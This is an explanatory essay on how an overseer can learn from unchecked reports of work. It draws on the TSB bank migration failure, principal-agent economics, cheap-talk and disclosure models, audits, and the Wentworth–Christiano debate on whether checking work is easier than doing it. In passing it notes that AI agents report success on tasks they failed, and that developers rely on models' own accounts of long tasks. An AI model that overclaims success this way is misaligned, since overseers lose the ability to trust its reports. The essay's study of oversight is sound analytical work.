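# Relying on Self-Reports and Third-Party Reports When Competence Cannot Be Verified

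## What an overseer can and cannot learn from a report

Most people depend on work they cannot judge for themselves, so they rely on what someone tells them about it. A patient relies on a surgeon's account of an operation, and shareholders rely on figures that managers prepare and an auditor signs. A manager who cannot read code relies on her engineer in the same way. Suppose he has spent months moving the company's records and services to a new computer system, and tells her that "the migration is finished and tested". She has to decide whether to switch the old system off, and his report is most of what she has to go on.

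Economists call the manager a principal, the person or body that delegates a task and depends on the result. The engineer, who does the task, is her agent. An agent can also be a firm or an AI system. In an early formal treatment from 1973, the economist Stephen Ross found elements of this relationship in nearly every contract, including the one between employer and employee.

The engineer's sentence is a self-report, which is an agent's own statement about its ability, progress or results. If the manager asks one of his colleagues or hires an outside auditor, she gets a third-party report, which is a statement about the agent's work by someone other than the agent or the principal. Verifying the work means establishing whether it is good without relying on anyone's word. She could do that by reading the code, if she knew how, or by watching the new system handle a normal day's traffic. An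 auditor's letter may be valuable, but it doesn't verify the work, because the manager still has to take the auditor's word.

### The TSB migration

This happened on a large scale in April 2018 at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was leaving a platform run by its former parent, Lloyds, for a new one built by SABIS, the IT arm of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), a penalty decision by one of the bank's regulators against its chief information officer, describes how assurances about the platform reached the board. On 5 April SABIS wrote to him that it was confident the platform was ready and "comfortable" that the tests still running would turn up nothing worrying. The letter also passed on written assurances from three of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical, which it had requested only the day before.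 All but one of these statements carried caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. The chief information officer then told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include the letter.

So the directors had the officer's report of SABIS's report, which was based partly on the suppliers' reports. They approved the final steps on 18 April, and the bank switched over that weekend. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking then failed. The problems spread to all 550 branches, and the bank took until December to fix everything.

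The claim that the new platform had been "tested" was only partly true. The platform ran on two data centres at the same time, and TSB had planned to test both together. A few weeks before the switch, the bank accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* to TSB (2022). The bank's IT staff did not see this as a risk, so nobody documented the decision or escalated it. After the switch, configuration errors across the two centres cut off customers trying to use the app and website. TSB later accepted that testing both might have caught the faults beforehand, as BBC News reported in *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

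The regulator fined the chief information officer £81,620 for relying too heavily on SABIS's letter, but did not find that he had been dishonest. A chain of reports can evidently mislead a board even when no one in the chain is shown to have lied.

### Able, tried, truthful

The manager may be unable to check whether her engineer can do the job, whether he tried, or whether he is telling her the truth. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. For example, a weak engineer may say frankly that he lacks the skill for the job, and an excellent one may skip the dull half of the testing and not tell her.

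TSB had reason to question SABIS's ability, since SABIS had never managed a service that depended on a large number of British subcontractors. The board would have found effort hard to judge, because the word "testing" could describe tests of one data centre or two. As for truthfulness, the Prudential Regulation Authority described the suppliers' and SABIS's confirmations as, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation. People who write such statements may be sincere, but they are telling the reader what they hope will happen.

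Economists usually study these gaps one at a time. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of markets for expert services, notes that an expert's ability may be known only to the expert, and that the customer may not see how much effort went into a diagnosis. It then sets both problems aside to concentrate on experts who know exactly what the customer needs and may profit from recommending or charging for something else. That is sensible in a model, but the manager cannot set any of these problems aside, because a failed migration looks much the same to her whether the cause was a lack of skill, effort or honesty.

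Overclaiming means reporting more work, or better work, than the agent did, whether or not the agent means to mislead. An engineer may overclaim by mistake because he ran the tests he knew about, they passed, and he believes the system works. He may also know that a test failed and mislead the overseer so that he gets paid.

The mistaken engineer needs better knowledge of his own work, which he might get from better tests, more training, or feedback on how his last few migrations turned out. Threatening him with a penalty helps only if it makes him check again before he speaks. The engineer who knows about the failed test needs a reason to disclose it, such as a penalty for concealment or some protection when he brings bad news. More training will not make him more candid, and might make him better at hiding things. An engineer who has avoided finding out whether there is a problem falls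 between these two cases, because he can truthfully say that he knows of none.

### How far a report should move a belief

Suppose that half of all migrations like this one succeed. This is the base rate, the success rate before taking any report into account. Suppose also that agents report success 98% of the time when they succeed and 60% of the time when they fail. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured such rates for AI agents. Out of 100 migrations, 50 succeed, and agents report success on 49 of them. The other 50 fail, and agents report success on 30 of them. The manager therefore hears "finished and tested" 79 times, and the report is true 49 of those times.

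Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(success, given a report of success) = (0.50 × 0.98) ÷ (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 0.49 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.62

The report has raised the probability of success from 50% to about 62%. That increase is useful, but few people would switch off the old system because of it.

If failed agents reported success only 10% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the probability that a report of success is true would rise from 62% to 0.49 ÷ 0.54, or about 91%. The report's value depends almost entirely on how rarely failed agents claim success. If successful agents always reported success instead, the 62% would rise by only about half a percentage point.

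The base rate of success also matters. The table gives the probability that an agent succeeded, given that it reported success, still assuming that successful agents report success 98% of the time.

| Failed agents who report success | 20% of tasks succeed | 50% of tasks succeed | 80% of tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% | 87% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% | 98% |

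In the top row, failed agents report success as often as successful ones, so a report of success doesn't change the probability that the task succeeded. A manager could still feel reassured in the right-hand column, but only because four in five tasks there succeed anyway.

An overseer can rely heavily on an agent's admission of failure even when its claims of success are weak evidence. With the original numbers, 21 of the 100 agents admit failure and 20 of them are right, so an admission lowers the probability of success from 50% to about 5%.

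The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether false reports come from error or deceit. Of every 100 failed agents in the example, 60 report success. Suppose 45 of these believe they succeeded and 15 know they failed. Making every agent honest would remove only the 15 lies, raising the chance that a report of success is true from 62% to 69%. If 15 were mistaken and 45 were lying, it would raise the chance to 87%. An overseer who does not know how many false reports are lies cannot tell whether making agents honest would make their reports much more reliable.

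All of this assumes that the manager knows the rates, which she cannot learn from the reports alone. She hears "success" 79 times in 100. She would hear it just as often if 79 migrations succeeded and every engineer reported the outcome correctly, which would make each report conclusive, or if engineers said "success" at that rate regardless of the outcome, which would make the reports worthless. Collecting more reports of the same sort will not distinguish these possibilities. She needs to compare the reports with the actual outcomes, or with a record of outcomes that somebody else has kept.

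TSB did have direct evidence of how often software described as tested at its supplier, SABIS, turned out to be defective. Parts of the new system, including the mobile app and cash machines, had gone live before the main switch, and every one of these early launches ran into problems. An internal report in October 2017, six months before the decision to go ahead with the main switch, found that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the bank for never formally reassessing SABIS in light of this evidence.

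### Search, experience and credence goods

How much ground truth an overseer sees depends on what she is buying. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only afterwards. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality, and asks how far a buyer can believe what the seller says about each.

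Claims about search qualities stay fairly close to the truth, because the customer will see the dress before paying. The seller can exaggerate by about as much as it would cost the customer to travel to another shop, and loses credibility by doing so. Customers can judge tuna only after buying it, so their main power is to refuse to buy the same brand again. Nelson argues that this is enough to keep sellers honest about what a product is for, since a stomach remedy sold as a foot balm would win few repeat customers. It doesn't stop sellers from claiming that theirs is the most soothing remedy on the market, and every maker has a reason to say so. A report that work was "thoroughly tested" seems closer to the claim that a remedy is the most soothing than to the claim that it is for upset stomachs.

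The prospect of repeat business also does little to discipline suppliers of work that a client buys only once. TSB found out within hours that its new platform did not work properly, so in that respect the platform was an experience good. But the bank could not practically return to the old one, and it was not going to migrate again the following year with a different supplier.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. The usual examples are repairs and medical treatment. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) notes that the customer can generally tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. If a mechanic installs an expensive new part, the customer can tell that the car runs again, but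 not whether adjusting the engine would have worked just as well.

Sometimes it is unclear even whether a service was sufficient. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that brake shoes replaced too early work exactly as well as brake shoes replaced on time. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist was negligent. Outcomes can therefore make a bad expert look good or a good one look bad. An overseer who hopes to learn from experience how much an agent's reports are worth may be scoring them against the wrong answers, which is a worse problem than having to wait for the evidence.

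These are better thought of as degrees of checkability than as three separate categories, since one piece of work usually has qualities of every sort. Our manager can look at the new login screen before she accepts the system. She will learn in the first busy week whether the system copes with the load. She may never learn whether the engineer needed six months or whether the backups would survive a fire.

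The degree also depends on the observer's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and doctors' families to undergo any of seven major operations. For customers without expertise, they mention the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The old part shows that the mechanic changed something, but only a customer who can interpret its wear can tell whether the change was needed.

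Some writers conclude from that last difficulty that an overseer without expertise can learn almost nothing from reports, because she cannot tell a good report or a good adviser from a bad one. Economists who study incentives argue that even cheap talk, meaning messages that the agent can send freely and nobody can check, can be informative when the agent's interests are close enough to the principal's. Others hold that reports from several third parties can stand in for expertise as long as the reporters are independent of the agent and of one another. The disagreement now matters to companies that develop AI models, because they give their models long tasks and often have the model's own account as their main source of information about how the work went. It is an open question whether their position is better than the TSB board's was, worse, or the same.

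## The view that only expertise can recognise expertise

Suppose a billion dollars, spent the right way, could cure cancer within five years, and someone alive today knows the right way. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), John Wentworth, a former data scientist who works on AI alignment, argues that Jeff Bezos still could not buy the cure, because he could not pick that person out from the thousands of others who claim to know. A perfect lie detector would not solve his problem, because many of the others would sincerely believe their claims.

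Wentworth thinks that once a person has plenty of money and power, the main bottleneck is knowledge, which money and power cannot buy. They are then like the nitrogen in a factory that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. If the factory has only a few grams of hydrogen, another thousand tons of nitrogen will make no difference.

A buyer who cannot judge experts faces the same problem when choosing an adviser to pick one or a teacher to explain the subject, since frauds also sell lessons. Wentworth recommends reading several viewpoints, looking at who profits from each, and eventually doing the work oneself to see what succeeds. He considers every method short of doing the work unreliable. By the same reasoning, he says founders who cannot program usually end up with bad software because they cannot tell which engineers are good. The manager in the migration example would likewise be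 in trouble before her engineer reported anything, because she could not judge the engineer's competence.

Wentworth's central claim is conditional: "When non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise." Few people would dispute this, but there is disagreement about how often non-experts are unable to tell the difference.

### Why the good experts may leave

A buyer who cannot tell good experts from bad may end up with one who is worse than average. Akerlof (1970) explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"*. His main example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to experts.

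Suppose a good expert's work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the expert 40 to provide, while a quack's work is worth nothing and costs nothing. One seller in five is good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects to receive work worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she will pay at most 20. The good expert would lose 20 on every job at that price, and so leaves the market. Only quacks remain, and a buyer who realises this will pay nothing. Yet she and the good expert could both have gained from trading at a price of, say, 70.

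A rich buyer cannot fix this by paying more. If she offers 100, the good experts come back, but the quacks stay too, and she pays 100 for work worth 20 on average.

She could fix it with a fairly poor test. Good experts will stay as long as buyers will pay 40, which they will if two in five of the remaining sellers are good. The table shows what happens if all the good experts and some of the quacks pass the test.

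| Quacks who pass the test | Good experts among those who pass | Most a buyer will pay | Does the good expert stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20 | No |
| 60% | 29% | 29 | No |
| 37.5% | 40% | 40 | Just |
| 25% | 50% | 50 | Yes |

If a quarter of quacks could pass a test, half of the buyer's choices would still be worthless, but good experts would have a reason to stay in business. So Wentworth's leaky filters may be more useful than he suggests. But quacks can study the test, and if they raise their pass rate from 25% to 60%, the good experts leave again.

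Akerlof also discussed institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Patients can rely on a licence instead of judging a doctor themselves, but only because other doctors have already judged that doctor.

### Louis XV and smallpox

Wentworth's best-known example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox on 10 May 1774. In the same year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two sons from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. The king was immensely rich and had some of the most respected doctors in Europe, but according to Wentworth, he could not have distinguished Jesty's remedy from those of the faith healers and others who would have offered him protection.

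Jesty's knowledge was hard to find. Letters in *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition*, written between 1798 and 1802, describe cowpox as well known in Dorset and nearby counties, but add that dairymen kept it as secret as they could because the disease made their produce seem unclean. Alfredo Morabia notes in an article for the James Lind Library that no medical journal described Jesty's experiment until 31 years later.

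But the king did not need Jesty, because Europeans already had another way to prevent smallpox. Inoculation meant infecting a healthy person with a little matter from a smallpox patient's sores, which usually caused a mild case followed by immunity. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu introduced it to England in 1721, and Voltaire recommended it to the French in a chapter of a 1733–34 book, according to Hektoen International (2021). In 1722 Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, reported that about one in five smallpox patients in parts of Yorkshire and neighbouring counties had died, compared with none of the 61 people he had inoculated. The technique then improved. *Fire with Fire* (Bennett, 2020), a history of inoculation, cites the registers of the Suttons, a family of English inoculators, which reportedly recorded six deaths in 55,000 inoculations between 1760 and 1767.

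Rulers with no medical training managed to hire skilled inoculators. Smallpox struck the family of Maria Theresa of Austria in 1767, killing a daughter and a daughter-in-law. Her ambassador in London then made enquiries, obtained a testimonial from leading British physicians, and recruited Jan Ingenhousz, a Dutch doctor who had gained experience with the English inoculator Thomas Dimsdale. Ingenhousz spent the summer of 1768 inoculating groups of charity children near the Schönbrunn Palace. The empress let him inoculate her family only after she was satisfied with the results. Catherine the Great hired Dimsdale himself that year and paid him £10,000 and a pension for life.

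France was more suspicious of inoculation. Most doctors still attributed illness to an imbalance of fluids in the body, and the Voltaire Foundation notes that giving someone a disease to prevent one seemed nonsensical even to many skilled physicians. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris, a high court, banned inoculation until the faculties of medicine and theology approved it. The medical faculty appointed a committee of six supporters and six opponents, who sent questionnaires to physicians across Europe and produced two conflicting reports. Bennett does not dismiss the doubters as reactionaries, because the details of cases were hard to verify and people could interpret the statistics in different ways. The faculty voted about two to one in favour but never formally resolved the matter. The Parlement still lifted its ban in 1768, six years before the king fell ill.

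A simpler reason for leaving the king unprotected was that people thought he was already immune. *La variole avant Jenner (XVIIe-XVIIIe siècles)* (Albou, 1995) reports that his doctors called his illness of 1774 a relapse because they believed he had caught smallpox at 18. Second attacks of smallpox are rare, so the earlier illness was probably something else, perhaps chickenpox, which the French used to call "flying smallpox". Inoculation could have shown whether the king was immune, and a doctor in Jamaica reported using it as such a test in 1775. But the court had little reason to try it on the king because it believed he was safe.

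The history therefore only partly supports Wentworth. Two empresses, neither of them an expert, bought the best protection then on the market, and the French court could have done the same. Robert Sutton, one of the English family, was running an inoculation house outside Paris, but the king's desperate doctors called him in only when it was too late. The new king, Louis XVI, accepted inoculation on 18 June 1774, less than six weeks after his predecessor's death, according to History News Network's *This is how the French monarchy changed people's minds about the necessity*. He had no more medical expertise than Louis XV, but he had just seen smallpox kill a man the court had thought safe.

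### Ways for a non-expert to tell

Critics of Wentworth's view have suggested several ways for a buyer to find real experts without becoming one. She could watch rival experts argue and notice which side leaves serious objections unanswered, which is also one of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's criteria for choosing between experts. She could also check how they treat popular misconceptions, since real experts tend to spend time correcting them, while frauds are often happy to repeat them.

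This works best against frauds who know they are frauds. A sincere but mistaken expert will answer objections too, and some quacks make their living by "correcting" common beliefs. The method would not have helped much in the dispute over inoculation. In 1757 the Viennese professor Anton de Haen asked, among other things, whether the practice saved more lives than leaving things to nature and whether the immunity lasted for life. According to Bennett, his questions set the terms of the debate for a decade, and both sides answered them at length.

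A trial lets the buyer ignore the arguments and look at results, as Maria Theresa did. But somebody still has to notice if whoever runs the trial leaves out the failures, and a trial tests only what its sponsor thought to test. Inoculating the charity children in Vienna could show whether patients survived, but not whether inoculation was good for a city, because inoculated patients could infect their neighbours. In London, smallpox caused a growing share of all deaths from the 1760s onwards, and some people blamed the inoculators.

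Bets and contests are easier ways to recognise expertise. In the sixteenth century, algebraists fought public duels by setting one another problems, and anyone could see who had solved more. A modern equivalent is the locksmith who posts videos of himself opening popular commercial locks. Wentworth objects that such contests reward whatever is easy to display. The locksmith can prove that a lock is weak, but thieves may be getting in through a window. This is a good reason not to rely on the locksmith for everything, but the building's owner can still let him deal with the locks and spend her own time on the windows. A beginner can also get better at recognising expertise by hiring a contest winner as her first teacher, then using what she learns to find a better one.

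Computer scientists have worked out how someone can test an ability that she lacks. Imagine a colour-blind woman with two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If he can see a difference, he will always be right. If he is bluffing, he will be right half the time, so his chance of giving ten correct answers in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten correct answers, she can be almost certain that he can tell the balls apart, although she still cannot.

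She can learn even more by questioning several experts separately. Theorists have proved that a checker with modest computing power can confirm the answers to extremely hard problems by questioning two much more powerful machines that cannot communicate with each other. The method works because it is hard to keep one machine's false answers consistent with the other's answers when neither has access to what the other said. This result is about mathematical claims, though. Questioning experts could not have shown that cowpox prevents smallpox unless somebody had observed what happened to people who caught cowpox.

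Wentworth replies that these proposals help a buyer answer a question she has already identified, but that the hard part is knowing which questions to ask. Louis XV's case supports him on this point. The faculty of medicine spent years considering whether inoculation was safe, while the question that mattered for the king was whether he had ever had smallpox.

The TSB board had a similar problem. Its directors could have asked SABIS anything, but one of the most useful questions was how many of the two data centres the tests had covered, and they would have needed to know something about such systems to think of it. A director with no technical knowledge could have asked what the tests had left out, but the answer would have depended on whether the person replying thought the omission was important and was willing to mention it.

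### Is judging work easier than doing it?

Most of these proposals assume that judging work takes less skill than doing it. If that is generally true, people can safely delegate tasks far beyond their own abilities. Some AI researchers hope to delegate even AI safety research to AI systems on this basis.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, thinks that most of the work people want to delegate is easier to evaluate than to do. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues similarly that people who could never build a smartphone can still tell which of two is better.

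Mathematics has clearer examples. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes only a moment. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if the primes have 1,000 digits each, a computer can still check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

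A reliable checker can also make the work itself easier. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that, even in very simple settings, writing text that satisfies a constraint can be infeasible for a language model alone but feasible with a checker that can determine whether a partial text can still be completed correctly. The result assumes that such a checker exists, and an overseer without expertise lacks one.

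Wentworth thinks the comparison with NP proves much less than it seems to. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy in general. He gives a counterexample in which checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop.

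Christiano replies that the customer does not have to accept every example. If she orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches, she may be unable to measure it precisely enough, but she can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, she can send back any program that does not obviously stop. Wentworth answers that this fails if the supplier is trying to fool her, because he will look for flawed work that seems obviously fine.

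The two also disagree about how good a checker has to be. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel qualified to review. Christiano points out that nobody would write papers on those terms either, and says that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Which of them is right depends on how much harm a missed mistake would do. A journal can survive publishing a flawed paper, but TSB had to get its one main switch right.

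Secure software is the hardest case for Christiano. An engineer writing it can keep to simple designs that she understands, but a checker has to rule out every possible attack on whatever design he receives. Christiano accepts that this is difficult and suggests that the customer ask another expert to look for vulnerabilities. An expert who finds one can prove it by breaking in, so the customer has to judge only the break-in. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato support part of this reasoning in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, which formally proves that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else has supplied.

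Christiano also looked at entries to a contest for code that appears innocent but hides a flaw, and found that laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objects that such evidence would rarely include flaws that people could not recognise even after an explanation. He adds that juries often fail to follow one lawyer's sound objection to another's case. Christiano's argument is stronger for software, where someone can settle a dispute about a flaw by attacking the code, while Wentworth's point about juries is stronger for work that nobody can test so directly.

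The mathematical examples also leave out that a non-expert may not know which test to use. Multiplying 83 by 97 is a useful check only for someone who knows that multiplication is the right test. When a question has a single right answer, an expert can also check someone else's answer by working it out herself and comparing the two, so checking an answer need not be harder for her than finding it. The manager who cannot read code cannot do this.

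Checking work is easier than doing it when the customer knows what would count as success and a single demonstration can establish it, as with factoring a number. Checking can be as hard as doing the work, or harder, when the result has to hold up in every circumstance or when the customer cannot say exactly what she wants. A contractor's program may have both problems. Software tools can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but writing a complete specification may take as much work as writing the program.

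A migration involves both kinds of checking. The manager can see whether a customer can log in, but she cannot confirm that no combination of heavy traffic and faulty settings will lock customers out. A colleague who says he has found a fault is also more useful to her than one who says he has found none, because he can show her the fault. This depends on his having a reason to look for it and being willing to speak up.

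## The view that incentives can make an unchecked report informative

An engineer who finds a fault needs a reason to report it, and economists have studied for decades how to give him one. Wentworth worries about experts who sincerely believe something false, whereas economists more often assume that the expert knows the truth and ask what he will choose to say. If that assumption is right, the manager only has to understand what the engineer wants, which is usually easier than understanding his work.

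Economists have disagreed about how much a listener can learn from unchecked reports. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticise both economists who assume that such reports generally lead to good outcomes and those who assume that nobody should ever believe them.

### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose the migration needs more money. The engineer knows exactly how much, but the manager knows only that it is between nothing and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. The manager wants to spend exactly what the job needs. The engineer wants £100,000 more than that, whatever the amount, as a margin of safety. Both mind a large gap between the budget and their preferred amount far more than a small one, so each one's loss is the square of that gap.

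If she believed his figures, he would add £100,000 to each. She would learn to subtract it, so he would add £200,000 instead, and soon the figures would mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that he can still tell her something, but only if he is vague.

Suppose he can say only "small" or "large". "Small" means that the job needs less than £300,000, and she budgets £150,000, the middle of that range. "Large" means that it needs between £300,000 and £1 million, and she budgets £650,000. If the job needs £200,000, he would like £300,000. Saying "small" gets him £150,000 less than he wants, but saying "large" would get him £350,000 more, so he tells the truth. He would exaggerate a little if he could, but saying "large" exaggerates too much. The boundary has to be at £300,000 because when the job needs exactly that amount, he wants £400,000, which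 is halfway between the two budgets, so he does not mind which word he uses.

The same reasoning shows how many different messages he can credibly send. Measure the amounts on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the agent's bias b, so that b is 0.1 here. As Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, the agent is indifferent at every boundary only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the shortest range has length x, then N ranges fill the scale when

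Nx + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias b of 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so he can use at most two. The table applies the formula to other biases. The typical error is the root mean square of the gap between the budget and what the job needs.

| Extra money the engineer wants | Most messages he can use | Manager's typical error |
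|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | £176,000 |
| £200,000 | 2 | £247,000 |
| £250,000 or more | 1 | £289,000 |

In the last row he has only one message, so she learns nothing from it and budgets £500,000 every time. Cheap talk therefore works when the two sides want nearly the same thing and the manager knows roughly how far apart they are. The engineer gains nothing from his bias. The manager corrects for it, so the average budget is £500,000 in every row, and her errors hurt him as much as they hurt her.

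The formula gives only an upper limit on how informative the report can be. If the listener ignores whatever the speaker says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he chooses them carelessly, she is right to ignore him. Two people can get stuck in this pattern even when their interests are close.

In laboratory versions of this game, people are often more honest than they need to be. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but still more than it predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe this as a persistent pattern with one sender and one receiver in their survey of such experiments, also called *Strategic Information Transmission*. Presumably some people dislike lying, but a manager cannot tell from her engineer's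 reports whether he is one of them.

"Finished and tested" is a harder case than the budget, because the engineer may want her approval whatever state the system is in. If he does, he would always use whichever words secured it, so no choice of words could make his report informative.

The engineer may still be able to tell the manager which part of the work is better. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which good he sells, so he loses nothing by saying honestly which is worth more. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and both sides are better off. Similarly, the manager could ask the engineer which half of the new system he trusts less.

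This trick is fragile, as Wolitzky points out, because a seller who is indifferent between two answers may choose based on any small private preference. Comparisons can also be slanted. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who may reject them all. The agent sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the principal, even when another would be better for both of them.

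The manager can sometimes learn more if random errors occasionally corrupt the messages she receives. In *Noisy talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura show that such errors make some communication possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where reliable messages would convey nothing. The improvement at a bias of 0.1 is tiny. A survey method for embarrassing questions uses a similar idea more practically. Each employee secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a six, and otherwise answers truthfully whether he has ever, for example, reported a test that he did not run. A "yes" no longer incriminates anyone, but the manager can still estimate the total. If 30% say "yes", about 16% of the staff have done it. The estimate depends on people following the instructions, and a guilty employee can always say "no".

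### Evidence that the agent can hide but not fake

The engineer could do better than rely on words alone if he had evidence to show her. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold any fact but cannot misstate one, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose a test run gives the new system a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and records it in a log that the engineer cannot alter. He wants the manager to think the score is high. If he says nothing and she assumes the average score of 50, every engineer with a score above 50 would show his log, and those who stayed silent would average 25. Once she realises this, everyone above 25 has a reason to show his log too, which lowers the average of the silent to 12.5. This continues until only an engineer with the worst possible score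 has nothing to gain by showing his log. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proved that a buyer who assumes the worst about anything withheld will get full disclosure, and Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

The manager can be this suspicious without technical skill, but only if she knows that the log exists. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption.

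Ronald Dye worked out what happens without that assumption. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. Managers sometimes have no forecast to publish and cannot prove that they have none, so those with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for managers with no news.

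Suppose a quarter of engineers have no log because the test never ran, and their systems are no better or worse than the rest. Then every engineer with a score below 33 hides his log. Out of 100 engineers, 25 have no log, and their systems would average 50. Another 25 have logs with scores below 33, averaging about 17. The manager sees no log from any of these 50 engineers, whose overall average is 33, so an engineer with a score of 30 does better by hiding his log than by showing it. Even if only one engineer in 100 had no log, those with scores below 9 would hide theirs.

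She can close this gap by agreeing in advance which tests he will run and asking for every result. A missing log then breaches the agreement, whatever the reason. The agreement also deals with an engineer who skips a test so that he can truthfully say he has no bad results. But she has to know which tests to list, and at TSB the important test was of both data centres together.

Too much evidence can also be a problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many, and found that she should expect the salesman to show her the most favorable ones. If 200 test results were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the ten best would average about 97. A manager who looked only at those ten could conclude little except that the other 190 were no better than the worst of the ten. This matters most to a non-expert, who can take in less of what the engineer hands over.

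Laboratory results support the general idea. Frechette (2017) reports that senders gave more information, and receivers responded to it more, when the rules made messages verifiable. In that experiment, unlike the ones on overcommunication, senders with unverifiable messages revealed less than theory predicts. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had senders make two claims, only one of which could be verified. Receivers were more likely to see the best evidence when the sender chose which claim would be verifiable, but they earned about the same as when they chose it themselves. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer who does not know which claims to check, although the receivers knew there were exactly two claims, whereas a manager has no complete list of what could be checked.

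### Random audits

When the engineer cannot prove what he says on the spot, the manager can check some of his reports later and punish him for false ones. Suppose a false report of success is worth £10,000 to him, and he keeps that money whatever happens. If an auditor catches him, he pays a penalty of £50,000. Honesty pays when

audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from lying

If the auditor detects half of the false reports she examines, an audit costs a liar £25,000 on average. The manager therefore has to audit 40% of reports before lying stops paying. The table gives the share for other detection rates and for a larger penalty.

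| False reports an audit detects | Audits needed, £50,000 penalty | Audits needed, £200,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | Impossible | 50% |

A huge penalty with a handful of audits may not be the cheapest solution, because an engineer can lose only his job and what he owns, and auditors make mistakes. Suppose the auditor wrongly condemns 10% of the honest reports she examines. Being honest then saves the engineer less, because he may pay the penalty anyway, so the manager has to audit 50% of reports at the £50,000 penalty. An honest engineer would lose an average of £2,500 per report. Raising the penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, but engineers would fear each mistake more, and good ones might leave, as good sellers do in Akerlof's market.

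If an auditor condemned honest and false reports equally often, no penalty would give the engineer a reason to report honestly. Audits therefore still require expertise, but from the auditor rather than the manager, and only for the reports that are audited. Wentworth would ask how the manager picks a competent auditor, and incentives for the engineer do not solve that problem.

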